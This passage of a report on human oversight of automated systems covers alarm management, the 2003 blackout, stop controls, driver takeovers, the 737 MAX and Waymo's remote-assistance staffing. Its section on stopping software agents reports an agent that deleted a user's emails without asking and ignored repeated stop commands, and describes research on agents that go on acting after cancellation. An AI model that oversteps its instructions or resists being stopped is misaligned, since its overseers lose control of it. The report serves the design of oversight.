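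False alarms remain common. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so 11% of flagged patients had it.

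Even that figure may make the model look better than it is, because it counts patients rather than alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways, using a version of the model without local tuning. It found six false alerts for every true one when each patient was counted once, but 24 when predictions were assessed throughout the stay. The second figure is closer to what a ward nurse would experience, so a hospital should ask the supplier for both.

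Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second version saves lives.

The evidence is more encouraging for another Epic model, which is designed to identify patients who are deteriorating for any reason. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that one hospital group connected the model directly to the teams that treat such emergencies, and mortality was 18% lower. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) adds that the teams were called out more often. This is an association, so other changes in care may explain part of the lower mortality. Still, it is sensible to send alerts to people whose job is to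 respond to them, and doing so does not require a better model.

### How industry manages alarms

Control rooms had too many alarms long before hospitals did. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Dickerson, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, notes that older nuclear control rooms have up to 2,500 alarms installed. The two main guides to managing alarms are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

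Under both, an alarm has to indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. Anything else belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. In a process called rationalisation, a team of engineers and operators reviews each proposed alarm, records why it is needed and gives it a priority. About 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more are high priority, either the plant is unsafe or the team has set the priorities wrongly.

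The IChemE Safety Centre collects the recommended limits for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms left on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

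An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) puts the power industry's average at 2,000 a day, or one every 43 seconds.

According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides. They are a reasonable starting point, but they are not measured limits of human attention. Poor alarm management contributes to accidents. The consultancy exida reports that the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of alarm rationalisation among the factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

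Engineers can also suppress unnecessary alarms. If a reading hovers around its limit and sets off the same alarm repeatedly, they can add a short delay or require the reading to move well back within the limit before the alarm resets. They can block an alarm that means nothing in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that is deliberately off. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

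Shelving can hide a real emergency. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert. The model's chance of ranking a patient about to develop sepsis above one who was not fell from 62% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think that mutes triggered by early false alerts silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. Ending the mute as soon as the patient's score rises further might avoid this, though a hospital would have to test it.

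### Applying the method to AI warnings

The same review works for an AI system. For the insulin system described earlier, it might produce this list:

| Event | What the nurse must do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose will become dangerously low within 20 minutes | Stop the pump and give sugar | High-priority alarm |
| No glucose reading for 15 minutes | Test a blood sample | Medium-priority alarm |
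| Insulin will run out in three hours | Replace it during the shift | Low-priority alarm |
| The system has revised its forecast | Nothing | Log entry |
| A network fault cuts off ten patients' readings | Call a technician and start manual checks | One alarm listing all ten patients |

An alarm's priority depends on how serious the harm is and how soon the nurse must act. The AI's confidence is a poor basis for setting priority, because the AI can be very confident about something trivial.

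Requests for permission need the same discipline. An agent that asks before opening every file gives the overseer hundreds of requests that need no thought, and the one that would delete a customer database looks much like the others. It is better to let the agent take harmless, reversible actions within fixed limits and ask only about the rest. (Queues of help requests from driverless vehicles also raise a staffing problem, which a later section covers.)

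The designer then has to check the total number of flags. If the detector in the base-rate example monitors 10,000 outputs a day, it raises about 509 flags, three and a half times the 144 recommended for one console. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the number of flags but miss more harmful outputs. Another option is to run a second automatic check on each flag before it reaches a person. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated errors, about 34 flags a day remain, and 27% of them are real. However, the two checks together catch 90% of harmful outputs, compared with 95% for the first check alone. The gain will be smaller if the checks share errors, as two AI models may.

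The figure of 144 also comes from process plants, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust its limits. An organisation should time its own reviewers, because they may need 30 seconds to check a misleading sentence but an hour to check a suspicious financial transaction.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon:

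| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. Soon afterwards, the software stalls while processing an alarm. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators have no record of it. |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the alarm program moves to the backup, still stalled. |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too. Both failures automatically page the IT staff, who do not tell the operators. |
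| 15:05 | A major transmission line touches a tree and shuts down. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms remain frozen. |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again. An operator replies that there have been no alarms, so he sees no problem. |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and shuts down. |
| 15:41 | A third does the same. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
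| 16:06 | A fourth major line, now overloaded, shuts down, and the blackout begins to spread. |

For most of this time, FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate data about the grid. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, though this would have been slow. Because they didn't know, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, and discounted telephone calls to the contrary.

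The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second layer of protection. But to fix a fault, an analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger for a program that estimated the state of the grid. The analyst then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. That program and another that warned of possible overloads were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04.

The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. FirstEnergy's operators also had no simulator training for emergencies. The Task Force calculated that relieving the fourth line would have required cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Working alarms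 would have given the operators an hour from the first line's failure to recognise the danger and act, but they might still have hesitated to black out so many customers.

### Making the warning system report its own failure

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the software flaw was somewhere in about four million lines of code. No utility can count on finding every such flaw in advance, so the warning system has to report its own failure. FirstEnergy's system did not do this, even though its alarms had failed before.

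The usual way to detect a failed alarm program is a heartbeat, a signal that the program sends every few seconds, and a separate watchdog that sounds an alarm when the signal stops. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the watchdog must not fail along with the alarm program. The standard, reproduced in WECC's *TOP-010-1*, requires the notification to go to the system operators. This would have fixed the problem at FirstEnergy, where the pages reached only the IT staff.

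A heartbeat signal can still mislead if it shows only that a program is running. After the restart, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed that the program was running, but the alarms were still frozen. A better test sends an artificial fault through the whole system at regular intervals and confirms that the alarm reaches the overseer's screen. The overseer also needs instructions for working without alarms, including which readings to check by hand and when to stop the AI system.

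An AI monitor needs the same protection, so the screen should show how many outputs the monitor has checked and when it checked the last one. This matters more as the monitor improves and raises fewer flags. At 509 flags a day, an hour without any would almost certainly mean a fault. At 34 a day, arriving at random, about one hour in four would pass without a flag, so a reader could easily miss that the monitor had failed. Planted test cases, which a later section covers, can also reveal whether the person reading the flags is still paying attention.

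## Overriding, stopping and taking over

An alert is useful only if the overseer can act on it. The overseer may want to reject or correct one output, halt the system, or take over the task, and the designer has to build in a control for each.

### Four kinds of intervention

For the insulin system described earlier, the four might work like this (the times are illustrative):

| Intervention | What the nurse must know | Control | Time | What the system does next |
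|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a dose | That this dose is wrong | "Reject" button | Seconds | Keeps the previous dose and asks again only if it has new data |
| Correct a dose | What the right dose is | Dose field | 1 to 2 minutes | Gives the nurse's dose and uses it in later forecasts |
| Halt the system | That something is seriously wrong | Stop button on the pump | Seconds to press, then about 8 minutes (with sugar) for glucose to stop falling | Gives no insulin until a nurse restarts it |
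| Take control | The patient's condition, recent doses and what the system was about to do | Manual mode | 5 minutes or more | Stops choosing doses but keeps displaying readings |

Stopping the pump requires the least knowledge, so it is the natural choice for a nurse who suspects a fault but cannot identify it. It should also depend least on the AI. The stop button should cut off the pump directly, because a command sent through the software may not work if the software has failed.

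Designers can easily neglect the last column. If the system proposes a rejected dose again five minutes later based on the same data, the nurse has to keep rejecting it and may eventually miss a repeat.

### Why a stop control needs a safe state

The EU AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left alone without causing harm. The safe state is usually harder to design than the button.

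A car is in a safe state when parked off the road, but not when stopped in the fast lane of a motorway, where the next driver may hit it. An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so if the crew switches off one system, someone or something else has to do its work until the plane lands. On a power grid, disconnecting an overloaded line pushes its current onto other lines, which may then overload too.

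Some safe states are safe only for a limited time. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but the patient may need insulin again a few hours later. The designer therefore has to specify how the system reaches its safe state, how long it can stay there and who takes over next.

Limits on normal operation can keep it possible to stop a system safely. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, gives speed limits, minimum gaps between vehicles and braking standards as examples. An hourly spending limit would do the same for an agent that pays invoices. If the limit is $5,000 and the overseer takes two hours to notice a fault, the agent can misspend at most $10,000.

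### How long drivers need to take over

If a system cannot reach a safe state by itself, a person has to take control while it is running. Most measurements of such takeovers come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

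The average was 2.72 seconds, close to the 3 seconds assumed earlier for an attentive driver in Tempe. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest coming from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same studies show what made the difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
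| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Alert with sound or vibration instead of a visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

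Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position before they act, so the first row does not mean that extra time is harmful. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each additional second of warning lengthened takeover by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so drivers still had most of the extra time left when they took over.

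Designers should plan for the slowest drivers rather than the average, because crashes involve the slowest drivers. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases, about 5% would have taken more than 7 seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some of them may have taken their time. However, the averages in the meta-analysis leave out drivers who never responded. Many participants also took over several times in one session, whereas a real driver may go months before facing a first takeover.

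### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

A driver who is asked to take over from an automated car can grip the wheel before understanding why. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, separates physical readiness, such as hands returning to the wheel, from the first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious once the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers take about the same time to become physically ready in different situations, perhaps because the response is largely a reflex, so that time is a poor measure of whether they are coping.

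Even a driver who makes a conscious input may not understand the situation. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but in one study that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time. Recommendations in the studies ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on speed, traffic and the definition of a good takeover. On average, drivers in these studies first acted after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended times left them another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. If the request comes far earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

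Recordings from real roads show that danger can continue after a handover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, so they had noticed something for themselves.

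In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, but it is a good reason to leave automatic emergency braking on during a takeover.

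### Taking over from a distance

A remote overseer has less time than one on the spot. The picture is already old when it appears on the screen, and the command then takes time to travel back. For a remotely driven car, the two delays add to the driver's reaction time, and the car can stop within the clear road ahead only if:

speed × (reaction time + total delay) + speed² / (2 × braking rate) ≤ clear distance

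Suppose the road is clear for 40 metres, the remote driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With no connection delay, the car can travel at up to 50 km/h and still stop in time. A delay of half a second reduces that to 44 km/h, and a full second to 40 km/h. Delay also makes steering harder, because a driver who cannot yet see the effect of a turn may turn too far and then overcorrect. If the connection fails, no commands arrive, so the car has to be able to reach a safe state without help.

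Distance causes other difficulties even where a second's delay matters less. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues) considers hypothetical reactors that operators run from another site. The operators rely on cameras and additional sensors to see what is happening at the plant. If the plant also has a local control room, the two crews need a dependable way to transfer control and verify who has it. Small differences between their screens, such as what a colour means, could mislead the crew taking over. A plant without a local control room might instead have a simple panel that on-site staff could use to shut down the reactor.

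### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their crews repeatedly overrode an automatic system that kept reactivating. The system, MCAS, pushed the nose down by tilting part of the aircraft's tail. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel that adjusted the tail electrically. If the sensor reading remained high, however, MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false reading:

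| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° higher | Countered MCAS several times, then cut the power to the tail motor and adjusted the tail by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, the last few times only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
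| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 59° higher | Countered MCAS twice, then cut the power, and apparently restored it later | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The pilots had a stop control that worked, but it left the Ethiopian aircraft in a state that its crew could not safely maintain. Two cutout switches disconnected the motor that moved the tail, which disabled both MCAS and the pilots' own electric adjustment. The tail then stayed where it was. On the Ethiopian flight, the tail was still pushing the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

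Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". To check this, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the tail moved as it would under MCAS, but the test did not include the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the captain's control column shake continuously and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

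The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement of the tail as a runaway, for which they had a procedure. MCAS moved the tail in bursts that either ended or could be countered, which probably made the fault harder to recognise. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and did not judge the pilots' performance, but its criticism of the test does not depend on how well they flew.

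In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, require Boeing to consider how all the alerts together would affect pilots. It also called for a standard way to validate assumptions about how pilots would respond. Air101 (2019) reported that an FAA official said the revised MCAS could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved.

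The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling back on the control column, and they must complete simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes. These changes address the false sensor reading, the repeated action of MCAS and the assumption about pilot response times separately, which is sensible because any one of these problems could recur.

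### Stopping a software agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it lost her instruction when its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space, and it kept deleting messages despite repeated commands to stop. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her account of running to the computer that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb".

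Yue sent her commands as messages to the model that was misbehaving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends stop controls that work outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Yue also needed a stop control she could reach from her phone.

Ending an agent's process does not always stop its work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has queued a task and made a reservation with an outside service. The overseer cancels the agent and revokes its password-like credential, and its process ends, but another program can still take the task from the queue and complete the reservation. Copies of the agent, scheduled jobs and credentials it has passed on cause the same problem.

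Many widely used tools only request a stop. *Airlock* (2026) reports that under MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a standard for communication between agents, has no single command to cancel every task. In a test described in *Nexus* (2026), researchers cancelled twelve-stage tasks after the third stage. Programs that checked for a cancellation before each stage stopped there, while the others completed all twelve. The system recorded every task as cancelled, so an overseer who relied on that label would have wrongly believed that they had all stopped early, the same kind of mistake the crew made at Three Mile Island.

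Zhu and Wang propose a two-part method for stopping an AI agent. The system first prevents the agent from issuing new permissions, and then every outside service rejects further actions that depend on permissions already issued. In their tests, a delayed action still went through after a cancellation alone or after the first part alone, but not after both parts. The system reports that the work has stopped only when every service has confirmed it. Otherwise, it reports that work continues or that the outcome is unknown. The method covers only services that have joined the scheme, and it cannot undo an action that a service has already completed.

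An agent may carry out some actions even while it waits for a person's approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can wait for approval before an action. In all five, when the agent had started two actions in the same step, one went ahead while the other waited for a decision, so a person who then rejected the plan was too late to stop the first. Language models driving unmodified frameworks triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic tasks, the models avoided it by making changes one at a time. Khan also built a separate gate for all actions, which blocked every violation found in the tests, provided that no action could bypass it.

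People may be unable to undo what the agent has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that people may remember a public message after the agent deletes it, and that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. The paper sorts actions into five classes by how well people can recover from them, and its software by default asks for approval for the three least recoverable. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few systems offer rollback, and even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

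Restarting a stopped agent has its own risks. Many frameworks save checkpoints from which the agent can continue. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found recurring failures in five such frameworks. These failures occur because a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice, for example, may pay it again. Before anyone restarts the agent, the overseer should compare the agent's records with those of the services it used.

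### Who may stop the system

The overseer also needs the authority to use these controls in time to prevent the harm. If a nurse has 22 minutes to correct a wrong insulin dose but a doctor's approval takes half an hour, the nurse cannot stop the pump in time. A decision to suspend the system for the whole hospital can wait for a senior manager, as long as nurses can protect their own patients in the meantime. Under the Singapore Consensus, the organisation that uses an agent sets the thresholds for intervention, and whoever controls the computers the agent runs on is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary.

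People may still hesitate to use a power they clearly have. Suppose an overseer sees a 10% chance that a system is about to cause $1 million of damage, and stopping it would cost $20,000. The expected damage is $100,000, so the overseer should stop it. But nine out of ten such stops will prove unnecessary, and each will have a visible cost that can be traced to the overseer, while doing nothing will usually cause no harm. A manager who demands an explanation for every unnecessary stop gives overseers a reason to wait until they are certain, which is often too late. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators would have faced this pressure even with working alarms, because they could not have been sure that the overloaded line would fail.

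An organisation can reduce this pressure by writing down in advance which signs justify a stop and judging overseers on what they knew at the time. It can also offer less costly interventions. The Singapore Consensus recommends a range of them, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it down completely. In the example above, a pause that cost $500 would be much easier to justify than the full stop. The case for these measures rests on reasoning about incentives, so an organisation should use drills to check whether its overseers actually stop the system when they should.

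Restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it, because a person can stop it on suspicion but needs to know that the fault is gone before turning it back on. On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the captain cut the power to the tail motor and then restored it. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again.

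## How many people are needed

A stop button helps only if somebody is free to press it, so the number of overseers an organisation needs depends on how often the system needs a person, how long each case takes and how long a case can safely wait. The number is obvious when each overseer watches one machine, as in Uber's test car, but much less obvious when one team serves a whole fleet or hospital.

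### Load and waiting time

The usual method comes from telephone exchanges. In the 1910s the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how many lines a given number of calls required. He started from the offered load, which is the average number of people (or lines) that the incoming work would keep busy:

offered load = requests per hour × average handling time in hours

The detector in the section on alarms raised 509 flags a day, or about 21 an hour. If each flag takes 30 seconds to review, the offered load is 0.18, so one reviewer would be busy only 18% of the time. If each flag is a suspicious financial transaction that takes an hour to check, the load is about 21, which would keep 21 reviewers busy at all times, day and night.

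Utilisation is the share of their time that people spend on requests:

utilisation = offered load / people on duty

A manager might aim for 100%, since anything less means paying people to wait. But requests arrive irregularly, and nobody can save up a quiet ten minutes to use in a busy spell. For one reviewer, with requests that arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is:

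average wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

With a handling time of 30 seconds, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 49.5 minutes |

At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.

Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. When reviewers are busy 90% of the time, people wait about 20 seconds on average if ten reviewers share one queue, compared with 4.5 minutes if a reviewer works alone, because one of the ten is usually about to finish. The benefit shrinks if only some of the reviewers are qualified for certain requests. Waits for a large team also stay short until it has almost no capacity left, so there is little warning before it is overloaded.

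### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers use a simpler measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can oversee. It equals the time a robot runs between requests for help divided by the time each request takes, plus one for the robot the person is helping. A driverless taxi that travels for an hour between requests and needs 30 seconds of help each time has a fan-out of 121.

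One person could oversee at most 121 taxis. With that many, the person would be busy every minute of the shift, and if two taxis needed help at the same moment, one would have to wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues later revised the formula to include the time robots spend waiting.

The formula also assumes that requests come independently, which is a more serious weakness. A storm, a network fault or a bad software update can cause many machines to send requests at once. If one person serves 43 taxis and a power cut causes them all to send requests at the same time, the last one waits 21 minutes, even if each request takes only 30 seconds to handle.

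### From posts to payroll

These sums give the number of people on duty, and the payroll has to be several times larger. The earlier figure of 4.2 people for a desk staffed around the clock left out leave, sickness and training. If these take up 45 days a year, someone on a 40-hour week works 1,720 hours, while the post needs 8,760:

8,760 / 1,720 ≈ 5.1

One such post therefore takes about five employees.

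*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks. The staff alternate between four days a week and three, averaging 42 hours, so four people exactly cover one post for a week before any leave. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. These breaks are sensible because vigilance declines quickly, but they leave 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a paid shift of 7 hours 45 minutes. If someone has to cover the breaks around the clock, each post needs nearly six employees instead of five.

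### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs the leading American robotaxi service. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual obstruction, it can ask a remote assistance agent for advice. The agent answers, then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

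Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help, so the request rates below are assumptions, as is the handling time of 30 seconds. The calculations also assume that the whole fleet is on the road and that any agent can take any request.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Offered load | Utilisation of 70 agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 agents | 36% | Almost none |
| 2 | 50 agents | 71% | Almost none |
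| 2.7 | 67.5 agents | 96% | About 8 seconds |
| 3 | 75 agents | 107% | Grows without limit |

At three requests per vehicle per hour, 9,000 requests arrive each hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. (A real queue could not outgrow the fleet if waiting cars do not ask again.) An increase of only 11% in requests turns an eight-second wait into a queue that never clears.

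The real load is probably lower in normal conditions. Some cars are always parked or charging, and Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. But agents are allowed to handle only the kinds of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 are available for any one kind.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, to 4,488 vehicles in November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). The February count of 70 agents appears to be the latest public one. If that number stayed the same, the agents would be fully occupied at 1.9 requests per vehicle per hour with 4,488 vehicles, and at 0.42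 (one request every 2 hours 23 minutes) with 20,000.

Waymo expects better software to keep reducing requests per mile. To serve 20,000 vehicles with the same staff and the same workload, it would have to cut requests per vehicle to about a seventh of the February level. If it instead kept the February ratio of agents to vehicles, it would need about 467 agents on duty and, at five employees per post, well over 2,000 employees.

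### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

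A rough sum shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars were on the road and each asked for help once every five minutes. That would be 9,600 requests an hour, enough to occupy 80 agents at 30 seconds each, which is more than Waymo later reported having on duty for all its cities. If a junction full of pedestrians took an agent two minutes to assess, the load would be 320. (Waymo has hundreds of cars in the city but has not published the actual figures for that evening.)

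Other people needed Waymo's staff at the same time:

| Who needed help | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cars awaiting advice | Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages |
| Emergency dispatchers | They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold |
| Passengers | One gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out |
| Stranded cars | People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases |

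The first figure comes from Waymo's data for the state regulator, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. It counts events, so a car that stopped three times is counted three times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* gives the number of hotline calls, and Fortune (2025) interviewed the passenger.

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency workers had to move at least two cars. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) had quoted a company representative who told the regulator of a "small number of instances" of obstruction. San Francisco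 acknowledged in a filing that its records were incomplete, so there may have been more incidents.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended it on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

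In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue of requests may have made the jams worse. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Each answer then frees fewer cars, and delays grow faster than the shortage of agents alone would explain. Smith was speculating, since he had no access to Waymo's system, but designers of such queues should allow for the possibility.

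Waymo apologised and began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces the number of requests. It also gave hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing it would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

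Reducing requests is the cheapest of these remedies and probably the most effective against another power cut. But it removes a human check that Waymo added as a precaution when its service was small, so it is safe only if the cars have become good enough at judging junctions where the traffic lights are out. It may also help little in a surge with a different cause.

Such a surge may have come on 4 July 2026, when crowds left a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded and some needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme traffic. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help from agents, however many are on duty. He added that a few dozen agents could not free 100 cars at once.

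### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, set out the answers at the end of March:

| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
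| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not given |
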